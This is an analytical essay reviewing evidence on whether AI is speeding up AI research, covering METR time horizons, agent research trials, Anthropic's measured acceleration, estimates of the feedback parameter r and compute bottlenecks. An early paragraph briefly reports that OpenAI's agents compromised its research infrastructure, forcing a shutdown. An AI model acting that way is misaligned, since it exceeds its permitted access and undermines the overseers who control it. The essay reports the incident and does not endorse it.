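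The formula assumes research always needs the same mix of steps. But when code takes almost no effort to produce, researchers will try ideas they would previously have skipped. Though these extra experiments are probably less valuable than the ones they would have run anyway, they still have some value, so the true gain may be somewhat larger than the formula gives.

Security incidents and limited computing power can delay research regardless of how much labour is available. On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. An experiment that needs a thousand processors for a week still needs them however quickly an agent writes the code.

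### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the time the task took people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

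The result describes how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long it can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model also doesn't succeed half the time at every task of that length. GPT-5, released in 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

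METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, which had been doubling roughly every seven months. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by early 2026, according to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). METR then ran short of hard tasks, and warned in May that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

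Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks in November, and their paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The earlier time horizons had already risen from 50 minutes to 12 hours in about eleven months, which is almost four doublings. This implies a doubling about every three months instead of every seven, although METR enlarged its set of tasks during that period.

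The trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

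Horizons on real work look much shorter. If OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, their 50 percent horizon inside the company is probably no more than about three hours, around a quarter of the 12 hours METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 on its tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at the stricter standard of 80 percent reliability. He finds that the horizons others have extrapolated from the models' general benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as on Google's. He adds that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October.

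Much of this gap is unsurprising. METR's testers start each task without background, as a new employee would, so someone who knows the project might finish a "12-hour" task much faster. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and an automatic check of the answer. In earlier work, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when evaluators judged the whole result instead of using an automatic check. Staff also choose what to delegate, and if they give better agents harder and vaguer jobs, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. Still, Naam's comparison is a strong reason not to read METR's horizon as the length of project that a laboratory can delegate.

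### Research questions without a checkable answer

METR's November update also included tasks that no program can score. Models did much worse on these, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites a report in MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, which is part of its own staff's job, and the staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

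The way companies train models partly explains the difference. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and the training process rewards those that succeed. This works best when a computer can check success quickly. A computer can check whether code runs, but can't easily check whether a research direction was a good choice. Epoch AI looked for a general acceleration in AI and found a clear one on benchmarks that consist largely of programming and mathematics, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check.

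The most detailed test of open-ended research comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public, so an agent could not look up the answers. The agent received each paper's central question, but not the paper itself, and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. The original researchers then graded the paper the agent wrote as they would a conference submission. They had spent months on the same question, so they could tell whether the agent had made progress.

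One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a tabular model no longer resemble its training data. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Their papers scored 2 ("Reject") and 1 ("Strong Reject") out of 6.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults in their computing environment, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Of the eleven project collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

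The problem was the agents' judgement. They started from sensible hypotheses, close to the original researchers' first ideas, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents spent less than half of their model-use budgets. An AI reviewer rejected every draft, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking their studies. Viet Nguyen, who graded the second paper, objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success.

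Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. A second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex, failed in nearly all the same ways.

Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the scores were so low that bias is unlikely to have changed the verdict. It is less clear how much the result matters for the pace of AI development, because Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how far progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended questions rather than steady improvement on a known measure. If it depends mostly on steady improvement, agents could speed up AI development considerably even if they remain poor at open-ended research.

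Agents have done well when the goal is to improve a known measure. For example, Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which agents beat human experts at optimising small language models and at using weaker models to train stronger ones.

In Anthropic's training-speed test, which also has a measurable goal, the model receives working code that trains a small language model and has to make that code run as fast as possible. This is useful work, and models are good at it because each attempt produces a quick, exact measurement. Anthropic reports the score as a multiple of the code's original speed, not of research speed. If such optimisation takes up a small part of researchers' time, then by Amdahl's law even a very high score would speed up research only a little.

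### What researchers report and what trials find

People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in familiar open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and outside experts predicted 38 to 39 percent. With AI, the programmers took 19 percent longer, according to METR's summary, reproduced on the mathematics education site 3Blue1Brown.

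That finding is now mostly of historical interest as a measure of AI's usefulness, because the tools dated from early 2025, when horizons were around an hour. METR has since found the trial hard to repeat, according to its February progress report (METR, 2026). Programmers who now rely on AI are reluctant to submit tasks that they might have to do without it, so the tasks on which AI helps most tend to drop out of the sample. Many also run several agents at once and do other things while they wait, so the time they spend on one task no longer reflects how much they got done. Both problems make AI look less useful than it is. METR has also tried to estimate time savings from transcripts of agents at work, which doesn't require anyone to give up AI but provides no comparison group.

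The AI companies' own figures come mostly from surveys and testimony. Anthropic reported that its staff thought the Mythos model made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* expresses doubt about this in its title, and urges the company to define the figure precisely or stop publishing it. METR (2026) had similar objections to a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and the framing could have influenced the answers.

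OpenAI gave a more concrete example in July, when it announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, doesn't mention this.

The 2025 trial suggests how far to discount such reports. Programmers expected a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI to take 76 with it, but it took 119, so they were wrong by a factor of about 1.6. An error of that size would eliminate a claimed speed-up of 1.5 times but leave most of a fourfold one. The larger problem is that staff may be answering a different question, such as how much more code they write.

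More code does not necessarily mean more research. Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view, has examined what the rise in Anthropic's code output implies for research speed, and the discussion of his post illustrates why the two can differ. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that each idea needs a fixed amount of code. If coding became instant, they could at most double the time they spend on everything else, so they would pursue twice as many ideas and write twice as much code. If a company's code output rises by much more than that, its researchers must be writing more code per idea. Some of the extra code may help, for example by testing an idea more thoroughly, but the company cannot count all of it as progress.

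### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR started instead by asking whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and then how much of the change was due to AI. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far on premise 1. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free in the analysis.

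The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

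Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. If the pace has risen to only 1.4 times its old level, the lower estimate, the same share gives about 1.3 times. Either would be a substantial effect for a single year, but both estimates concern progress on well-specified tasks, where AI has been advancing fastest.

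Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80 percent because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of this evidence has more than one plausible interpretation, and that researchers at both organisations are still unsure how to read it.

A doubling of overall progress would imply that researchers were getting much more than twice as much done. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through both better algorithms and more training compute. If each used to supply half of the progress and only the algorithms sped up, the algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If algorithms had supplied two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5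 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

Discovering better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so progress rises with the square root of labour when computing power stays the same. A speed-up of two to three times therefore requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, she estimates that perhaps ten times as much is needed today. Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about twelve. A tenfold increase would be like each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which she considers far more valuable than hiring nine more colleagues per researcher.

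Cotra's tenfold result is close to the twelvefold self-report, but this match is less impressive than it looks because her result depends heavily on the speedup in overall progress she starts with. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same steps give algorithms improving 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast and labour multiplied by about 2.6 to 3.2, before allowing for discoveries getting harder. Her argument still shows that a twelvefold self-report and a twofold rise in the pace of progress can both be roughly true.

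The doubling also bears on how tightly computing power limits research. Tom Davidson, whom Pethokoukis interviewed in 2025, argues in *Updates from METR report* that it rules out the strongest version of the view that extra labour helps little without more computing power for experiments. Davidson (2026) thinks computing power could still become a limit later, which he always found more plausible. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

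Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company reaches when capabilities advance at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's assessment as evidence that it already has. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon lists Google's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. The companies define their thresholds differently, so this does not prove that Google is behind, but evidence from Anthropic alone can't establish how fast the whole field is moving.

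### What the laboratories could publish

In a July 2026 note, METR said AI companies had released a lot of useful data over the previous six months, including in the model documents for Mythos and GPT-5.6, but called for many more facts. It referred readers to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* for a specific "wish list". Two METR researchers had just written that paper with seven other economists. METR considers the effect of more capable AI on the rate of algorithmic progress to be the most uncertain relationship in the paper's models.

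To estimate that effect, an outsider would need data covering the same months on how much less computing power the company needs to reach a given level of performance, how many researchers it employs, how much computing power it uses for experiments, and how much work its agents do. OpenAI has begun to publish data on its agents' work, and it wants the law to require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improvement. Redwood Research would also like an independent party to survey staff and managers, so that a company is not the only source of information about its own speed-up.

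## Whether each improvement in AI makes the next one easier

METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled, which could be a one-time gain or the start of a continuing acceleration. Premise 2 of the growth argument, that each gain leads to further gains, requires a continuing acceleration. Economists can state exactly the condition under which acceleration continues, but they have struggled to measure whether it is met, and most of their central estimates are close to the threshold.

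### When the loop speeds up

When a technology does its own research, its growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), where A is the technology's level. Progress therefore speeds up if r = λ/β is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. For AI software, A is efficiency, the amount of work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling multiplies A's growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long.

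Take λ = 1 and β = 0.8, which makes r 1.25. Each doubling then takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes about ten and a half months and the third about nine, and the whole series adds up to

1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + … = 1/(1 − 0.87) ≈ 7.7 years

In theory, infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight years. If β is 1.25 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last. The doublings then continue forever at a slowing pace, and their total time has no finite limit.

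| Improvement in A | r = 1.25 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 times (5 doublings) | 3.9 years | 5 years | 7.3 years |
| About 1,000 times (10 doublings) | 5.8 years | 10 years | 25 years |
| About 1 million times (20 doublings) | 7.2 years | 20 years | 164 years |

A loop with r below 1 can still achieve a lot. At r = 0.8, it makes software a thousand times more efficient in 25 years without more chips or human researchers. The two loops are also hard to tell apart at first, because the faster one is less than four months ahead after two doublings.

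Researchers call an acceleration that continues with no additional chips or people a "software intelligence explosion". Any real one would have limits. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) points out that even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Efficiency also has ceilings. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the low-level programs that run on AI chips. If these already use half of what the hardware can deliver, perfecting them could at most double their efficiency. AI that is good mainly at this sort of optimisation could produce a burst of progress that ends once the remaining gains lie elsewhere.

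Any estimate of how far away the overall ceiling lies is guesswork. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a paper from the research group Forethought that Tom Davidson co-wrote, puts it 6 to 16 factors of ten beyond the software that first automates AI research, or about 20 to 53 doublings. In the example with r at 1.25, the loop reaches the lower ceiling after 7.2 years and the higher one after 7.7. The ceiling therefore greatly affects how capable AI eventually becomes but barely affects when the explosion happens.

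### Estimates of r for AI software

Nobody has yet observed AI doing all of its own research, so every estimate of r comes from years when people did most of it. These estimates use the steady-growth result from the idea production function, in which technology grows r times as fast as research effort, so dividing technology's growth rate by that of research effort gives r. If software efficiency and research effort both triple each year, r is 1.

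Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gave some of the first estimates of r. The best known is about 0.83, for computer chess. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared the growth of research inputs with how quickly efficiency had doubled in several kinds of AI software, and estimated that r was between 1 and 4.

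Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, measured research effort in two ways. When they counted the papers published in a field, r was well above 1 for language models. They also used OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. Its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models roughly tripled. If computing power counts for two thirds of research effort and staff for one third, r is about 0.96, half the figure from counting papers.

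*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the latest estimate. Most earlier work measured the computing power needed to *train* a model to a given standard. Tadepalli relies mainly on the computing power needed to *run* one, because this determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can support. His main data are the prices of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, efficiency by this measure rose 3.2-fold a year. He combines this with three estimates based on training and divides the result by the growth of laboratory staff.

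| Source | Data | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of AI software | none | 1–4 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision, papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, OpenAI's inputs | 0.96 | none |
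| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models, laboratory inputs | 1 | none |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

All the central estimates are well above the one third that Bloom and colleagues' figures imply for the whole economy, and well below the 5 they imply for computer chips. Most of the ranges include 1.

The agreement among the central estimates is less reassuring than it looks, because several of them draw on the same few studies of software progress, and those studies disagree widely. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold annual gain in efficiency but list other estimates ranging from 1.5-fold for training small models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. The tenfold figure is from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If research effort triples each year, r is about 0.4 with the lowest of these figures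 and 2.1 with the highest, so the choice of efficiency estimate alone can determine whether the loop is predicted to explode.

The figures for research effort also have problems. Language models borrowed important techniques from computer vision, and OpenAI's staff read academic papers, so neither a count of papers in one field nor one company's payroll captures all the research behind a better model. Ho and Whitfill suspect this makes r look too low, since academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies. They also have only an average rate of software progress and must assume it stayed constant. Tadepalli divides an efficiency gain measured from April 2024 to November 2025 by staff growth measured largely since late 2022. He calls his data "individually weak" and "somewhat cobbled together".

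Forecasts based on these numbers share their weakness. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a probability of about 60 percent that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten. These estimates come from a simulation that draws values at random from ranges Davidson and his co-author considered plausible. One commenter on the LessWrong version worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. That worry seems fair, because the simulation shows what follows from the chosen ranges, and much of the disagreement is about the ranges.

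Measuring research effort by the number of AI researchers also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli notes that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore divides progress into *efficiency*, which is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already perform, and *capability*, which is the share of research tasks it can perform. Each has its own r, and the loop accelerates only if both are above 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. The company gains no additional AI labour if only capability improves, because it spreads the same chips over more tasks.

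Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizons and estimates that each doubling of the horizon enables AI to do about 60 percent of the remaining work that only humans can do. This gives an r for capability of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. When he draws all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions hold in 49 percent of cases, though he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. An explosion never happens in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but happens in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

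The capability figure depends on whether METR's tasks are a fair sample of AI research, and time horizons on OpenAI's internal work are much shorter and seem to have grown more slowly. But Tadepalli's estimate could fall by two thirds and still be above 1. A better measure of efficiency would do more to answer the question than a better measure of capability.

### METR's calibration

An r above 1 guarantees acceleration only when AI does all the research and more efficient software adds research effort in proportion. At present people do much of the work, so a better model may add less. The calibration that METR publicised in July, by Cunningham and colleagues, allows for this by multiplying three quantities. The loop sustains itself if

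r · (gain in research effort per point of capability) · (points of capability per unit of software progress) > 1

A "point" here means one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that METR also used at Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1. They estimate that multiplying software efficiency by about 2.7 (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale) adds 6.5 points, based on the relationship between models' scores and the computing power used to train them. Each point must therefore increase research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15 percent.

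To see how close Anthropic was to the threshold, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that the older model made engineers no more productive, and accept for the sake of argument the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point. Research effort would have had to rise nearly twelvefold to meet the threshold.

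The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it covers only people's productivity, which is one part of research effort. For both reasons, the true return is likely below 9 percent. But an average over 16 points would hide any recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, the return over those points would have been about 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. METR calls the calibration "very loose".

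Another complication is that the loop might accelerate only some of AI's capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The loop needs only narrow capabilities, so AI could improve rapidly at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, while improving slowly at running a warehouse or treating patients. Premise 2 would then be true but would give little support to premises 3 and 4.

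Some readers of METR's November assessment take it as evidence that the loop is already strong enough. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reaches a similar date and stresses that METR observed no strong diminishing returns. This is evidence against a low r, since steeply diminishing returns ought to have shown up. But the assessment didn't test a loop running on fixed resources, because Anthropic was buying a great many chips at the time. Even with r below 1, AI progress would also speed up for a while as AI took over more of the research.

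### Chips as a limit on AI research

AI systems that do research need chips to run on and additional chips to test their ideas. If software improvements let a company run ten times as many of these AI researchers on the same stock of chips, each has a tenth as much computing power for experiments, and many might spend their time waiting to run them.

The simplest way to allow for this is to make research effort depend on both inputs:

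S = (labour)^(1−c) · (computing power)^c

With computing power fixed, only the labour term can grow, so the loop accelerates if (1−c)·r is above 1. Ho and Whitfill estimate c from computing's share of research spending, which they guess is between 59 and 75 percent. If c is two thirds, (1−c)·r is a third of r. Even their highest estimate of r, 1.89 for language models, then gives 0.63, which is too low for the loop to accelerate.

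Others give labour more weight. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, uses an exponent of 0.55 for labour, which turns the same 1.89 into 1.04. An earlier calculation, quoted in a discussion titled *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, used 0.6, based on a guess that AI research with a tenth of the computing power would be 2.5 times slower. Changing the guess to three times slower cuts the estimated benefit of doubling the labour from a factor of 2.3 to 1.56, so the result is weak evidence either way.

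The formula also assumes that labour can always make up for a shortage of chips, if there is enough of it. In economists' terms, the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1. If the elasticity is below 1, fixed chips set an absolute limit on how fast research can go, and no value of r can produce an unending acceleration. With labour L and computing power K weighted equally, the general formula is

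S = (½·L^ρ + ½·K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where the elasticity is 1/(1−ρ). The table shows how much faster research becomes when labour increases and the number of chips doesn't.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ρ = 0) | 3.2 times | 10 times | no limit |
| 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | 2.8 times | 6 times | 32 times |
| 0.67 (ρ = −0.5) | 2.3 times | 3.3 times | 4 times |
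| 0.5 (ρ = −1) | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through the case of ρ = −0.2 and gets the same limit of about 30. A thirtyfold speed-up, if it lasted, would still fit decades of software progress into a year or so. A limit of 2 would speed up AI research without transforming it. Current experience hardly distinguishes the two cases, because ten times the labour would give a speed-up of 2.8 with the higher limit and 1.8 with the lower one, and estimates of AI's contribution to Anthropic's algorithms are too uncertain to choose between those figures. METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck over the next year is therefore compatible with a severe one a little later.

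In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity using changes in the relative price of researchers and computing power. If companies respond to cheaper computing by using much more of it per researcher, the two are good substitutes. Labour and computing power appear to be strong substitutes when Whitfill and Wu count all research computing, but the elasticity is close to zero when they count how many experiments a company can run at the scale of the largest current models.

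The same history can support both results. Suppose a company acquires ten times as many chips while the largest models also come to need ten times as many. The company has ten times the computing power but can't run any more full-size experiments than before. Whether chips have become plentiful depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Total computing power is the right measure if techniques that work in small models nearly always work in large ones, but the number of full-size experiments matters more if small tests are often misleading. Whitfill and Wu had limited data, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the results inconclusive.

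The industry's history is some evidence against a low elasticity. The ratio of chips to researchers has changed by several orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit, which would be surprising if research needed them in nearly fixed proportions. This evidence is much weaker for full-size experiments, which have not become plentiful in the same way.

Eth and Davidson make the main reply to the compute objection, which is that better algorithms get more out of each chip. If software becomes ten times more efficient, a company can train a model as good as last year's with a tenth of the computing power, so it can run ten times as many experiments at that level. In the formula for S, effective computing power rises along with A even though the stock of chips is fixed. Labour and effective computing power grow together, and the original condition, r above 1, applies again.

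This reply works well for experiments at a fixed level of capability, but less well at the frontier, where companies tend to use efficiency gains to train a more capable model instead of a cheaper one. A full-size experiment on the best model that a given stock of chips can train still takes as many chips as before. The strength of the reply therefore depends on how informative small experiments are, which is the same uncertainty that separates Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

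Many past improvements also helped only because computing power was growing. Tadepalli cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues that breaks down a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, while improvements that help equally at any scale contributed only about 2.6. On that evidence, software progress might slow sharply if companies stopped getting more chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more optimistic interpretation, in which researchers looked for techniques suited to large models because they expected to have larger computers. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have looked for other techniques, though nobody knows how much they would have found.

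### How fast computing capacity is growing

In practice, the supply of chips is not fixed, which makes it harder to tell what is driving the recent acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR overstated AI's contribution. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company whose researchers become more productive also has good reason to buy more computing power for experiments. Accounting for this with Greenblatt's exponents, Tadepalli estimates that AI caused less than 50 percent of the acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of 80 percent. With those exponents, quadrupling experimental computing power would by itself make software progress almost 1.9 times as fast, before allowing for discoveries getting harder.

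Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Both companies' figures include the cost of serving customers, so they don't show how much went to research.

The industry as a whole is expanding more slowly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. The leading companies' computing power has grown faster than the total because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI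 computing power tripled in 2025.

They can't do this indefinitely. If a company's computing power grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, computing power would contribute about a third less to the growth of research effort, and AI labour would have to make up the difference to keep progress at the same pace. The supply of that labour is growing quickly. The world's capacity to run AI agents increased 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power increased 2.6-fold. But as the number of AI researchers per chip rises, a shortage of experiments to test their ideas would begin to matter.

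With r near 1, AI software can therefore continue improving at its present rate as long as research effort, including chips, keeps roughly tripling each year. This doesn't require a software intelligence explosion, but somebody has to pay for the chips. The money might eventually come from the growth that AI itself produces. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this wider loop in a model of the whole economy.

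## AI as a tool for invention outside AI

Economic growth can pay for more chips only if AI raises output in the rest of the economy. To keep raising output, AI has to produce new inventions as well as cheaper ways of doing existing work. This is premise 3 of the growth argument, and the evidence for it varies widely by field. In 2026 AI solved famous mathematical problems faster than mathematicians could read the proofs, while testing a new medicine in patients still took years.

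### Light bulbs, dynamos and microscopes

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) sorts technologies by how long they raise growth. The light bulb raised output per hour as workplaces installed it, because people could see better and had fewer accidents. Once every workplace had light bulbs, the gain was complete and growth returned to its old rate. The electric dynamo raised growth for longer because it kept improving and prompted further inventions, such as new factory layouts, each of which also raised growth for a time. Economists call inventions like the dynamo general-purpose technologies.

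The microscope is an example of a third kind of technology, an "invention in the method of invention", which lets researchers discover more for the same effort. An AI system that answers customers' questions more cheaply is like the light bulb. If the same system helps a chemist find a better battery material, it is also like the microscope. Premise 3 depends on this second use.

In the idea production function, a microscope raises θ, the general productivity of research. Baily and colleagues expect such inventions to raise growth for a sustained period. But if ideas get harder to find, the extra growth from a single improvement in research methods fades, as it does after a one-time doubling of research effort. For a lasting effect, θ has to keep rising:

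growth rate of A = (λ · growth rate of S + growth rate of θ) / β

With λ at 1 and β at 3, AI would have to make research 3 percent more productive every year, doubling its productivity about every 23 years, to lift TFP growth from 1.3 to 2.3 percent a year. That improvement has to hold for research across the whole economy and continue indefinitely, which makes it harder to achieve than it looks next to the pace of AI progress. TFP growth would also rise slowly, reaching about 1.7 percent after ten years and 1.9 percent after twenty.

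Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI is both a dynamo and a microscope. Their evidence that it is a microscope comes partly from patents, what companies tell investors, and what people ask AI systems about. These indicators are good evidence that researchers use AI, but much weaker evidence that a given amount of research now yields more. In an earlier version of the paper, they add that the existing growth trend already includes the fading benefits of past information technology, so AI has to more than replace those benefits before growth rises.

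### Mathematics

If AI speeds up discovery in any field, it should do so in mathematics, which has fewer physical obstacles than almost any other. Mathematics needs no laboratory or patients, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published a count on 2 December. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and asks how many of the top 100 have been resolved. In the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, 32 of them were. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. The count also tests the suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a general statement. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

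Thirty-two problems in six months is 16 times the pace of the best earlier year. That pace can't last, because it would exhaust the remaining 68 problems in about 13 months. After that, progress would depend on how quickly mathematicians or AI systems find new questions worth asking, which the count doesn't measure. Ranking by mentions also favours problems that mathematicians like to discuss. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead ranks problems by having language models compare pairs of them for importance, including their scientific and practical impact.

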